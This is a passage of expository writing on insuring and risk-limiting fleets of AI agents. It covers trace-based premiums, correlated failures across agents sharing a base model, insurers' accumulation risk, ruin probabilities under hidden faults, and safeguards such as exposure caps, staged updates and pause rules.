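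Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue for pricing a whole job, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. Their unit is an episode, which consists of the customer, the task and the trace, meaning the record of everything the agent did. They call the approach trace-economic underwriting. Fixed rules, and not a language model, turn each trace into an estimated loss L, and the premium is

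(1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L),

where θ and λ set the extra charges for average losses and for the worst 5% of losses.

In a worked example from Xu and colleagues, an agent repairs code that reads dates and then runs a migration on a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test, and add no risk. Nearly all the risk comes from the migration, which overwrites records without a trial run. Xu and colleagues estimate a 22.1% chance of a $29,200 loss, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. They put the CVaR at about $18,300 and the premium, including a $50 fee, at $12,324.

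That CVaR must be too low. If a job has a 22% chance of losing $29,200, then it loses that money in all of the worst 5% of cases, so the average loss in those cases can't be below $29,200. With this correction, the premium would be at least $15,600.

Across 25,000 simulated episodes, a single premium for everyone was off by $17,700 on average, while premiums based on traces were off by $569. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, more accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only changes who pays for them. Using the same estimates to select 19% of jobs for human review cut the CVaR by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule, which triggered an intervention whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool, affected 26% of jobs and left a CVaR of about $5,000.

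The calculations use real traces but hypothetical losses. The rules set both the dollar amounts and the assumed benefit of a review. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but as Xu and colleagues say, it doesn't make the amounts right.

Their rule calls in a human when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review. Because the rule considers only expected costs, it can let through an action that could ruin the firm. For the financial customers in their study, a review costs $220. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of losing a million dollars has an expected loss of $100, so it would go through without review, even at a firm with only half a million dollars left. Chen's interface would stop the payment if αₛ were below one in 10,000 and the quote were honest.

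The insurer can be ruined too. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, premiums covered claims and costs in 79.8% of cases when λ was at its highest value, 1.0, but in only 23.8% when it was 0.3. The simulation included no starting capital, so these figures are not ruin probabilities, but they suggest that an insurer would need a large reserve or very high prices, and high prices drove simulated customers away. Having more customers would not solve the problem if a faulty model update can hit all of them, because that part of the risk does not average out.

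### Operators who respond to the price

The discussion so far assumes that the company running the agent follows the contract. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers a company that wants to pay as little as possible, and adds clauses to make honesty the cheapest option.

One clause bases the charge on the total exposure of everything under common control, so splitting the same business among several accounts doesn't lower the charge. This would also partly fix the problem with separate budgets, at least for what the company pays.

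Another clause covers malformed tool calls, which destroy nothing and which a naive contract would therefore reward as perfectly safe. In Chen's larger test, Kimi K2.5 got the format wrong about 36% of the time, while three other models never did. Chen would send each malformed call to a human and charge a fee for it.

The last clause deals with companies that declare a reliable model and run a cheaper one. The penalty must be at least the gain from the false report divided by the chance of detection. If a company would save $200 and has a 30% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $667.

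Given these clauses, Chen proves that honest behaviour is never worse for the company than any of the five kinds of manipulation in the model. The proof assumes that the company keeps one model for the whole contract and that every profitable lie has some chance of detection. It doesn't cover other kinds of manipulation. Because of limited liability, a penalty deters only a company that can pay it.

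## Many agents on one model: shared failures and insurance

A shop that gives each of its agents a separate budget, as Chen's interface allows, can lose several budgets at once if the agents share a faulty model. How much extra it should hold in reserve depends on how strongly the failures are linked. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this with a simulated fleet in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but they don't write on its behalf, and they call the paper preliminary. They chose all the parameters for illustration, so the dollar amounts below are not estimates for any real system.

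### A simulated fleet

The simulated agents handle customer service. In each episode (one customer session), an agent takes up to 12 steps that could do harm. In 3% of episodes, something compromises the agent, such as instructions hidden in a customer's message. At each step, a compromised agent has an 18% chance of taking a harmful financial action, compared with 0.4% for an uncompromised one. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 91%, compared with 5%. The compromised agent's losses are also larger and harder to recover.

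A common factor links the agents. For each agent, the program calculates

√r × F + √(1 − r) × ε,

and the agent becomes compromised if the result is below −1.88. F and ε are random draws from a standard normal distribution. All agents share the same F, while each has its own ε. The threshold gives every agent a 3% chance of becoming compromised, whatever the value of r. At r = 0 the agents are independent, and at r = 1 they all become compromised together or not at all. Nagaraj and Lee set r to 0.55. They borrowed the formula from banking, where F is the state of the economy and the agents are borrowers who may default. For AI agents, the shared cause could also be a bad model update that worsens every agent's judgement at once.

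They then calculated the capital needed per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level, but did not state whether the measure is value at risk (VaR) or expected shortfall. The average loss is $59 per agent.

| | Capital per agent | Total for 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent with its own reserve | $2,245 | about $575,000 |
| 256 independent agents sharing a reserve | $153 | about $39,000 |
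| 256 agents on one base model sharing a reserve | $782 | about $200,000 |

An owner who wrongly assumed the agents were independent would hold about a fifth of the capital the fleet needs. A rough calculation from the formula suggests that this reserve would run out about 10% of the time instead of 1%. In the worst 1% of cases, more than 100 of the 256 agents are compromised at once, compared with about 15 or more for independent agents.

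A fleet on one model still benefits from diversification, because even when F is bad, many agents avoid failure and individual luck averages out. The $782 is 65% less than the $2,245 for a single agent, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their own result when they write that such a fleet gets essentially no benefit.

However, adding more agents can't remove the shared part of the risk. Nagaraj and Lee prove this in a simpler model, where each agent loses an average of 0.15 units through its own errors, and a shock with a 3% chance makes every agent lose one more unit. In a very large fleet, losses from the agents' own errors average out to 0.15 per agent. The 3% of cases with a shock all fall within the worst 5%, so they make up three-fifths of those worst cases. The average loss in the worst 5% is therefore 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75 per agent, compared with 0.15 if there were no shock. A simulation of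 2,048 agents with the shock gave 0.752.

### Limits per episode and limits for the fleet

A safety limit can apply to one episode or to the whole fleet, and a limit on one may not protect the other. Nagaraj and Lee set limits on the financial loss, data exposure, compliance breaches and chance of catastrophe in a single episode. They chose a set of safeguards that met all the limits, then tested those safeguards under worse conditions. Doubling the chance that an agent becomes compromised broke the limits on financial loss and catastrophe, but raising r from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none of the limits.

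This is because each agent's risk stays at 3% whatever the value of r, which only affects how many agents become compromised together. By the formula, in the worst 1% of cases, at least 41% of a large fleet is compromised at the lower value of r and at least 67% at the higher value. A company that tests its agents one episode at a time would get the same results at both values, even though the fleet would need a much larger reserve at the higher value. To notice the difference, the company would have to run many agents under the same conditions, such as the same model update.

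Even for a single episode, whether an agent meets a loss limit can depend on the risk measure. Nagaraj and Lee set a financial loss limit of $2,500. Without safeguards, the 99% VaR is about $17,000 and the 99% expected shortfall is about $166,000. As they add human review and ways to reverse an agent's actions, the VaR falls below $2,500, but the expected shortfall never does.

The difference comes from rare transfers that nobody can reverse, with a median size of $80,000. Even with review, about 0.066% of episodes end in one. As with the oil rig's insurer, the VaR can miss losses this rare, but at $80,000 each they add about $5,300 to the expected shortfall, and that amount alone is twice the limit.

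At a 0.066% chance per episode, an owner running a million episodes a year would expect about 660 irreversible transfers, or $53 million at $80,000 each. Nagaraj and Lee's limit of 0.1% per episode would have allowed 1,000. If a single transfer would ruin the company and episodes were independent, keeping the annual chance of ruin below 1% would require a rate of about one in 100 million episodes.

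The average of 660 doesn't depend on the correlation. With independent episodes, the company would see one or two a day and could budget for them. With a strong common factor, it might see none for weeks and then hundreds in one afternoon, before anyone could turn the agents off.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the owner should remove the agents' ability to make such transfers, for example by routing the transfers through a separate system with its own authorisation. They prove that nothing else is enough, but the proof assumes that review can never block an irreversible action. They acknowledge that the result weakens if review sometimes works, as it does in their simulation. The advice still seems right for very large numbers of episodes, since even a reviewer who catches 99% of dangerous transfers will let some through.

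### How often different models make the same mistake

The value of r matters greatly, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such parameters the central open problem. The closest measurements come from tests that give many language models the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

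Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they were from different developers. This is worrying for a company that wants a variety of models, since it will probably choose among the most accurate ones.

The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how alike the models are, though. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this using the errors of other models on the same question. They tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. Their score is zero if two models share no more wrong answers than expected and one if they share as many as possible.

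They also measured how different the models were, using answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. A program compressed two models' answers together. If the combined file was hardly larger than one model's answers alone, the two had many patterns in common. After a correction for how often each character appears, the shared-error score fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. The score barely changed with differences in the meaning of the answers, going from 0.141 to 0.139. So a company can't choose a good backup model just by checking that its answers differ in meaning.

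*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a higher rate of agreement in a specialised field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A shop that asked several models about a refund rule and followed the majority could therefore do worse than one that used only the best model.

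*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. It compares these with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Some of the correlation between the models is weak evidence of shared faults, because forecasters who all give an event a 30% chance have the same error if it happens, even if 30% was the right forecast.

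*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports lower correlations. It gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and compared which ones each model got right. The highest correlation was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others.

Suppose a shop uses one model to issue refunds and another to check them, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 10% of the first model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.38 it would miss 44%, and with 0.65 almost 70%. A second copy of the first model might miss nearly all of them. A different model is therefore a better checker than a copy, but it would still miss far more mistakes than multiplying the error rates suggests, because that calculation assumes the errors are independent.

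### The case for variety and separation

None of these studies measures r for a fleet of agents. They give every model the same questions, whereas the agents in a fleet usually work on different ones. Two agents that make the same mistakes on customs forms will fail together only if both have to fill one in. The agents may also have different instructions, tools and permissions. A fleet with varied work could therefore have a much lower correlation than the benchmarks suggest, even if all its agents use one model. The reduction would be smaller for a fleet that handles thousands of nearly identical refunds.

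A company can also divide its fleet among several AI models. Suppose the agents in Nagaraj and Lee's simpler model ran on two AI models with independent faults, each with a 3% chance of a shock to its half of the fleet. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases would fall from 0.75 to 0.66 per agent. With ten AI models, it would fall to 0.32.

As with the kitchen fires and the flood, whether a second model lowers the risk of ruin depends on the reserve. If the two models fail independently, there is a 0.09% chance that both fail and a 5.9% chance that at least one does. Using two models therefore cuts the risk of ruin from 3% to 0.09% for an owner who can absorb the failure of half the fleet, but nearly doubles it for an owner who can't. If the two faults had a correlation of 0.5, both models would fail 1.5% of the time, so the first owner's risk would only be halved.

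Updating agents in stages can limit shared failures without a second model. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the average irreversible harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases, counting one catastrophe as one unit. In their example, this average is 0.304 if a shock can reach every agent. By their formula, it drops to 0.039 if the shock can reach only a tenth of them, as when a company tries a new model version on 10% of its agents first. Staging helps only if the fault shows up before the company updates the rest. A fault that appears once a year, such as a mistake about year-end tax rules, could easily go unnoticed in a two-week trial.

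Separate deployments also make it harder for a fault to spread. An agent might write a wrong refund rule into a shared document, where other agents read it and copy it into their own notes. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, how far the fault spreads depends on the average number of agents that each affected agent passes it to. If that average is below one, the fault dies out after reaching a few agents, but if it is two, the fault can reach about 80% of the fleet. Dividing that fleet into eight groups that share nothing would limit a fault that starts in one group to about 10% of the agents.

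The groups have to be separated along every route by which a fault can spread. Suppose each affected agent passes a fault to an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and 0.4 through messages. Neither route alone could sustain an outbreak, but together they pass the fault to an average of 1.2 others, enough to reach 31% of the fleet. An owner who separated the agents' passwords and files but let them all message one another could miss this combined effect. Adding the two averages assumes that an agent that picks up the fault by one route can pass it on by both.

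Agents that influence one another can also fail together even if they don't share a model. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each agent causes 0.15 units of harm on average through its own independent errors, plus a fraction of the average harm caused by the others. That fraction is normally 10%, but it rises to 60% in a stressful period, which has a 3% chance of occurring. Average harm is then 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 under stress. However large the fleet, and even if every agent runs on a different model, the average in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall.

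The example assumes that agents copy one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals did, but nobody has tested whether stress changes this. For now, the example gives a reason to check how agents behave in groups, but it does not show that variety among agents fails.

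### What insurers will cover

A company that can't hold a large enough reserve might buy insurance. Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale, because many of their customers may depend on the same model. They use the term "accumulation risk" for the build-up of possible claims from one cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of base models account for more than 80% of deployments. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, but the co-authors also include people from other insurers, universities and AI companies.

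Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability. These policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced, which is called silent cover. An insurer that doesn't know which customers rely on which model is like the home insurers that, before Hurricane Andrew, hadn't tracked where the houses they insured were.

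*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions as of May 2026. Of the 461 combinations with an identifiable position, 53% explicitly covered the threat, 28% were silent and 20% excluded it. The comparison relied mainly on public materials, including marketing, rather than signed contracts or paid claims, so the true share with reliable cover is probably lower than 53%.

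AI exclusions are spreading in liability insurance. Since 1 January 2026, US insurers that use Verisk's standard policy forms have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion in late 2025 for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary to correct for unpriced risk, but point out that excluding AI leaves businesses without cover when they most need it.

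Other insurers offer affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. Armilla's policies go up to $25 million and AIUC's up to $50 million. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 by backing the guarantees that AI companies give their customers. Each guarantee has a limit, premiums rise with use, and regular reports could reveal a cluster of failures early.

A limit on each policy doesn't cap the insurer's total loss. If 1,000 customers each have $25 million of cover and use the same model, one fault could cost the insurer up to $25 billion. The insurer could also cap all claims from one event at, say, $500 million. That might save it from ruin, but if all 1,000 customers claimed, they would receive at most $500,000 each on average. Leung and colleagues expect caps of this kind, and exclusions for failures at model providers, to be among the first responses to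 accumulation risk.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude currently uninsurable accumulation risks, such as losses from failures at model providers. This makes sense for an insurer, but it removes the cover that a fleet owner needs most. The owner of 256 agents can absorb scattered errors with a fairly small shared reserve, but a fault in the base model could exhaust it, and the insurer would pay nothing under the exclusion. The owner should therefore calculate the risk of ruin from a model failure as if the policy didn't exist. Even without the exclusion, a widespread failure could bankrupt the insurer before it had paid everyone.

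Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers accumulated losses across many policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a mistake by a model provider. For hurricanes, insurers pass part of this risk to reinsurers, or to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay the insurer if a specified event occurs. Leung and colleagues consider whether similar arrangements could work for AI:

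| Arrangement | Main obstacle or limit |
|---|---|
| Promises by model providers to cover customers' losses | Providers won't accept open-ended liability for what customers do with their models |
| A mutual insurer owned by its policyholders | Works best if the members have similar risks |
| A reinsurance pool | Hard to define who belongs and to keep out the worst risks |
| Catastrophe bonds | No agreed measure of an AI failure that matches the actual losses |
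| A government guarantee | Little political support before a major loss |

A hurricane catastrophe bond can base its payout on a measurement such as wind speed. A bond that paid only for AI outages would miss the losses from a model that stayed online but approved the wrong refunds for a week. Trout and colleagues still think the most extreme risks may require catastrophe bonds, government guarantees and a mutual insurer for leading AI developers. They also think ordinary cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

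An owner can arrange a backup model from another provider without waiting for any of this. Leung and colleagues list a backup among the options already available, and add that the second model must be able to take over in practice. It would be most useful if the first provider had an outage or released a bad update. It would help less with mistakes that both models make, and an owner who sees no sign of a fault has no reason to switch.

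## What each limit does when dependence is unknown

Testing each action separately can't show whether an agent's failures will happen together, just as testing each agent separately can't show this for a fleet. A small example shows how much this matters for each kind of limit.

Suppose the online shop's agent takes 1,000 actions in a run. Each action has a 0.1% chance of failing, each failure costs one unit of money, and the sixth failure exhausts the reserve. The agent's earnings don't refill the reserve.

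If failures are independent, the number of failures in a run roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Under that distribution, 0.37% of runs have five or more failures, and 0.06% have six or more. The worst 1% of runs therefore includes all those with five or more failures and some with four. The average number of failures in this worst 1%, the 99% CVaR, is 4.4.

Now suppose that 1% of runs have a hidden fault, such as a bad update, that raises the failure rate to 5%. To keep the overall rate at 0.1%, the rate in the other runs must be about 0.05%. A faulty run averages 50 failures and almost always ends in ruin, so the ruin probability is about 1.0%. The faulty runs are also the worst 1%, so the CVaR is about 50.

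| | Expected cost | Chance of any failure | Ruin probability | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 63% | 0.06% | 4.4 |
| Hidden fault in 1% of runs | 1 | 40% | 1.0% | 50 |
| Worst possible dependence, separately for each measure | 1 | 100% | 16.7% | 100 |

The expected cost is 1 in every row because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts are dependent. An expected-cost limit therefore can't distinguish these agents, even if the owner knows about the fault. A chance constraint that counts any failure as unsafe would even rate the agent with the hidden fault as safer, because its failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

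The ruin probability and the CVaR do rise with the fault, 17-fold and 11-fold, but only if the model includes it. An owner who measures the 0.1% and assumes independence will calculate a ruin probability of 0.06% and a CVaR of 4.4 in all three cases. The agent with the hidden fault would then pass a ruin limit of 0.1% and a CVaR limit of 5, but exceed both by a factor of ten in practice.

### The worst cases

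The 16.7% comes from Markov's inequality. If a share q of runs has at least six failures, those runs add at least 6q to the average number of failures per run. The average is 1, so q can't exceed 1/6. It equals 1/6 if exactly six randomly chosen actions fail in one run out of six and nothing fails in the other runs. Each action then fails with probability 1/6 × 6/1,000, which is 0.1%.

The CVaR bound follows from subadditivity, the rule that the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs. Each action fails in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of its worst 1%, so its CVaR is 0.1. The CVaR of the total over 1,000 actions is therefore at most 100. It equals 100 if all 1,000 actions fail together in 0.1% of runs and none fail in the rest.

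*Weak comonotonicity* (2018) describes this as a general pattern. The CVaR of a sum of losses is highest when the losses all rise and fall together, but the worst case for VaR has a complicated structure and is hard to calculate. The worst-case ruin probability is easy to find here only because every failure causes the same loss.

No single kind of dependence is the worst for both measures. The ruin probability is highest when six actions fail together in a sixth of runs, but the CVaR is then only 6. If all 1,000 fail together, the CVaR is at its highest and the ruin probability is only 0.1%. An owner who assumed the worst case was all actions failing at once would therefore underestimate the highest possible ruin probability by a factor of 167.

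These bounds are also too wide to be of much use. A failure rate of 0.1% is compatible with a ruin probability anywhere from 0%, if exactly one action fails in every run, to 16.7%. *Static marginal expected shortfall* (2025) makes the same criticism of risk bounds in general and concludes that narrowing them takes more information about the dependence. To keep ruin at or below 1% under any dependence, the owner needs a reserve that lasts until the hundredth failure, whereas one that lasts until the fifth is enough if failures are independent.

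The gap disappears if the 0.1% holds for each action *whatever has happened earlier in the run*, and Chen's interface places this form of condition on its quotes. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 is drawn for each action, and the action fails if the number is below its current failure probability. If that probability never exceeds 0.001, every action that fails would also have failed in the independent case with the same random numbers, so the ruin probability can't exceed 0.06%. The hidden fault breaks this condition because several early failures make it likely that the run is faulty, and the chance of another failure is then close to 5%.

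### Low correlations

Measuring the correlation between failures does little to rule out the bad cases. The correlation between any two actions is only 0.024 under the hidden fault, and 0.004 in the case with the highest ruin probability. With a correlation of 0.1, the CVaR can reach 100, for example if all the failures happen in 1% of runs, in which 10% of actions fail.

De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024), in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this. Losses can stay below any positive limit on their correlation, however low, and still be perfectly linked in extreme cases while looking independent in all others.

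Their example is a bank with 1,000 equal loans, each with a 1% chance of default in a year and a correlation of at most 0.1 with any other loan. In ordinary years the defaults are independent, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.1%. But there is also a 0.1% chance of a year in which every borrower defaults, which raises the 99.9% VaR from 20 defaults to 1,000. A bank with 30 years of records has a 97% chance of never having had such a year, so the defaults in its data would look independent.

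The factor of 50 depends on the crash having a probability of exactly 0.1%. At 0.09%, the VaR would still be only slightly above 20, because it excludes losses rarer than its cut-off. The broader point still holds, since the CVaR would remain high. An agent's equivalent of the bank's record is a log of normal operation, which may not include the conditions under which everything fails.

### A floor under the ruin probability

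A larger reserve would help with the hidden fault in the 1,000 actions. An agent whose reserve lasted until the hundredth failure would survive almost every faulty run. But if an agent keeps running indefinitely, some faults will ruin it however large its reserve is.

Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, study an insurer whose claims depend on a hidden state that chance fixes at the start. Once the state is fixed, the insurer follows Lundberg's ordinary model. Its overall ruin probability is therefore an average over the states:

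ψ(u) = P(state 1) × ψ₁(u) + P(state 2) × ψ₂(u) + …

Here ψ₁(u) is the ruin probability in state 1 with a reserve of u, and likewise for the other states. The hidden state makes the claims dependent, because a run of frequent claims suggests a bad state, in which more frequent claims will follow. Ruin is certain in any state where premiums don't exceed expected claims, so a larger reserve can lower the overall ruin probability towards the probability of being in such a state, but not below it.

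Take the earlier insurer with exponential claims, one claim per unit of time and premiums 20% above expected claims. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a bad state with 30% more claims. Premiums are still 18% above expected claims averaged across both states, but they are below expected claims in the bad state.

| Reserve | Ruin probability without the bad state | With a 5% chance of the bad state |
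|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| 40 | 0.11% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0.000005% | 5.0% |

This floor exists only because the 30% increase is larger than the 20% margin. If claims rose by only 10% in the bad state, the probability of ruin would be 3.7% at a reserve of 20 and would fall towards zero as the reserve grew. An insurer could also remove the floor by raising premiums by more than a twelfth, though it might lose customers. An agent's owner usually has less room to do this, because the agent's equivalent of a premium is the value it earns from each action.

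Over a short horizon, a large reserve can still keep the ruin probability well below the 5% floor, because the reserve shrinks by an average of only 0.1 per unit of time in the bad state. At that rate, a reserve of 100 lasts about 1,000 units of time.

A hidden state that affects the size of claims can be worse. Albrecher and colleagues give a case in which claims are exponentially distributed in every state, but their average size varies so much between states that they look heavy-tailed overall. With suitable numbers, they have the same overall distribution as the independent heavy-tailed claims discussed earlier. But with a reserve of 1,000, the chance of ruin is about 20% instead of 0.5%, and a larger reserve would barely reduce it. Claims pooled from many such insurers would look the same in both cases, so the owner has to know which claims came from the same insurer.

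*A survey of some recent results on risk theory* (Avram, Biard and colleagues, 2014) approximates the probability of ruin as A + B/u for a large reserve u, when the hidden state can vary continuously. A larger reserve reduces B/u but not A. The survey suggests that a regulator could read A as the share of insurers that will fail whatever their capital.

Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel (2013), in *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities under dependence*, say that "ruin" in this setting can also mean that the firm stops an activity after realising it isn't profitable. This is a much better outcome than bankruptcy. If the insurer in the table starts with 40 and stops for good when its reserve falls below 20, it has a 7.8% chance of ever stopping. Its chance of bankruptcy is less than one in a billion, because a single claim would have to use up the remaining 20. A real insurer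 can't stop this cleanly because it still owes cover on the policies it has sold, but an agent often can, unless it has already made commitments that will cost money later.

### Robust estimates

One remedy for an uncertain model is to calculate the risk under the worst of many similar models. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) do this for ruin in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. They start from a convenient baseline model and consider every model within a chosen distance of it. The distance between two models is the average amount by which the random paths of one must be changed to match those of the other.

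The smallest change to the baseline that causes more ruin is to alter the paths that already come close to it. The worst-case ruin probability therefore equals the baseline probability of ruin with a smaller reserve, which makes it easy to calculate.

In Blanchet and Murthy's example, one heavy-tailed claim arrives in each of 100 time units, and premiums are 10% above expected claims. The baseline replaces the claims with Brownian motion, a continuous random movement that matches only their average and variance. Blanchet and Murthy use claim data to choose a distance from this baseline large enough to include the true process with high probability. The last column approximates the true ruin probability, and the approximation becomes accurate for large reserves.

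| Reserve | Baseline model | Worst nearby model | Large-reserve approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 23% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 200 | about one in 20 billion | 1.0% | 0.09% |

The worst-case calculation requires a reserve of about 200 to keep the probability of ruin below 1%. Blanchet and Murthy say the baseline requires 60, but their own results imply about 70, because the probability of ruin is 1.0% both in the worst case with a reserve of 200 and in the baseline with a reserve of 69.4.

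The extra caution was probably unnecessary at this level, since the approximation suggests that a reserve of 100 already keeps ruin well below 1%. It matters more for stricter limits such as 0.1%, where the baseline would require a reserve of only about 90 and the approximation gives nearly 200. Choosing a thin-tailed model for convenience is therefore riskiest for an owner who wants a very low ruin probability.

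A robust estimate covers a hidden fault only if the chosen distance from the baseline model is large enough. For the 1,000 actions, the baseline assumes independent failures, and the distance between two models is the average number of failures per run that must be added or removed to turn one into the other. With a distance of 0.05, the worst model adds one failure to runs with five, two to runs with four, and then three to some of the runs with three. This raises the ruin probability from 0.06% to 2.4%.

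The model with the hidden fault is at a distance of about 0.9 because faulty runs have many more failures than ordinary ones. A neighbourhood wide enough to include it would also include models with a ruin probability of 25%, which is above the earlier maximum of 16.7% because these models can also have more failures on average. An owner who chose the distance from test runs without the fault would probably make it much smaller and exclude the faulty model.

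The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have a similar limitation. Their guarantee holds under any dependence between steps, as long as each probability stays within its learned range. If the failure rate in the shop's example could never exceed 0.2%, the chance of ruin would be at most 1.7%. But the range would have to extend to 5% to cover the hidden fault. The worst case would then be 5% at every step, and no policy that took all 1,000 actions would pass.

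### Exposure caps

A hard cap on exposure needs no probabilities. Exposure here means the most the agent could still lose on actions whose results nobody knows yet. Because the sixth failure causes ruin, the owner can let the agent start a new action only if

failures so far + actions with unknown results, including the new one ≤ 5.

Even if every pending action fails, the total is then at most five, so ruin is impossible whether the failures are independent, caused by the hidden fault or dependent in some other way.

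The cap slows the agent when results are delayed. If the shop learns each result after an hour and the agent can have only five actions in progress at a time, 1,000 actions take at least 200 hours. After two failures, the cap drops to three. A reserve that lasted until the eleventh failure would double the initial speed. If results appear immediately, the cap causes no delay, but it still stops the agent after its fifth failure.

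A cap has to be strict enough to cover the worst case. If the owner instead halves the cost of each failure, for example by lowering the maximum refund, ruin takes 12 failures and the highest possible ruin probability halves to 8.3%. But a faulty run still has about 50 failures, so the ruin probability under the hidden fault stays at 1.0%.

The cap also depends on knowing the largest possible loss. This is easy for a refund with a fixed limit but much harder for an email or a database command, where a failure that the owner estimated at one unit of loss might cause 20. If several agents draw on the same reserve, the cap has to apply to all their pending actions combined.

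### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario for the 1,000 actions might assume a 5% failure rate, which means about 50 failures, far more than the reserve can absorb. The owner would need a reserve that covers nearly 70 failures to have a 99% chance of surviving such a run. As with insurers' stress tests, the owner doesn't need to know the probability of the fault, but someone has to think of the fault and guess its severity. If the failure rate were 20%, the agent would have about 200 failures, and a reserve for 70 would run out. A scenario doesn't replace a ruin limit, because it doesn't determine how much an owner should spend on protection against an event of unknown probability.

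The owner can avoid guessing the severity by running the test in reverse to find the failure rate that gives a 50% chance of ruin. For the 1,000 actions, that rate is about 0.57%, less than six times the normal rate. The owner can then consider whether a new model version, a confusing policy change or a broken tool could plausibly raise the rate that high. If so, the reserve is too small or the agent has too much freedom, regardless of the average failure rate in testing.

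### Pausing after early losses

A pause rule uses the agent's failures as a warning. If the shop sees every failure immediately and pauses the agent at the third, the agent never reaches a sixth, so ruin is impossible. When failures are independent, the rule stops about 8% of runs, all unnecessarily.

If every failure were visible immediately, pausing at the fifth failure would prevent ruin just as well and stop only 0.4% of independent runs. Pausing earlier is safer when failures are discovered late. For example, a customer may take days to report a wrong refund while the agent keeps working. The table shows the chance of ruin in a faulty run when each failure becomes visible only after a given number of further actions.

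| Actions taken before a failure becomes visible | Ruin in a faulty run, pausing at three failures | Ruin in a faulty run, pausing at five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 64% |
| 50 | 46% | 92% |
| 100 | 88% | 99% |

At a failure rate of 5%, the agent makes its third mistake after about 60 actions on average. If mistakes are discovered 100 actions late, it will usually have made several more before anyone sees the third. A pause rule therefore depends on finding failures quickly, and checking a sample of refunds within minutes might help more than lowering the threshold.

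The timing of the failures can help the owner decide whether to restart the agent. In the example with the hidden fault, about 2.5% of runs reach three failures, and about 40% of these are faulty. A run is more likely than not to be faulty if its third failure comes within about 180 actions, but almost certainly has no fault if it comes at action 900.

This suggests pausing only when three failures fall within 180 actions of each other. If failures are independent, that rule would stop fewer than 1.5% of runs instead of 8%. It no longer guarantees against ruin, because six failures could be spread across the run, but the owner could add a second rule that always stops the agent at the fifth failure. Choosing the 180-action window also requires knowing roughly how bad the fault is. A fault that raised the failure rate to only 1% would produce failures further apart and might not trigger the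 first rule.

Pausing can't help when losses arrive together. If 1,000 agents each take one action at the same moment, the third and sixth failures appear at the same time, so a pause after the third can't prevent the sixth. The same is true of one agent whose single command affects many customers. An exposure cap would still work in both cases, because it applies before the actions start.

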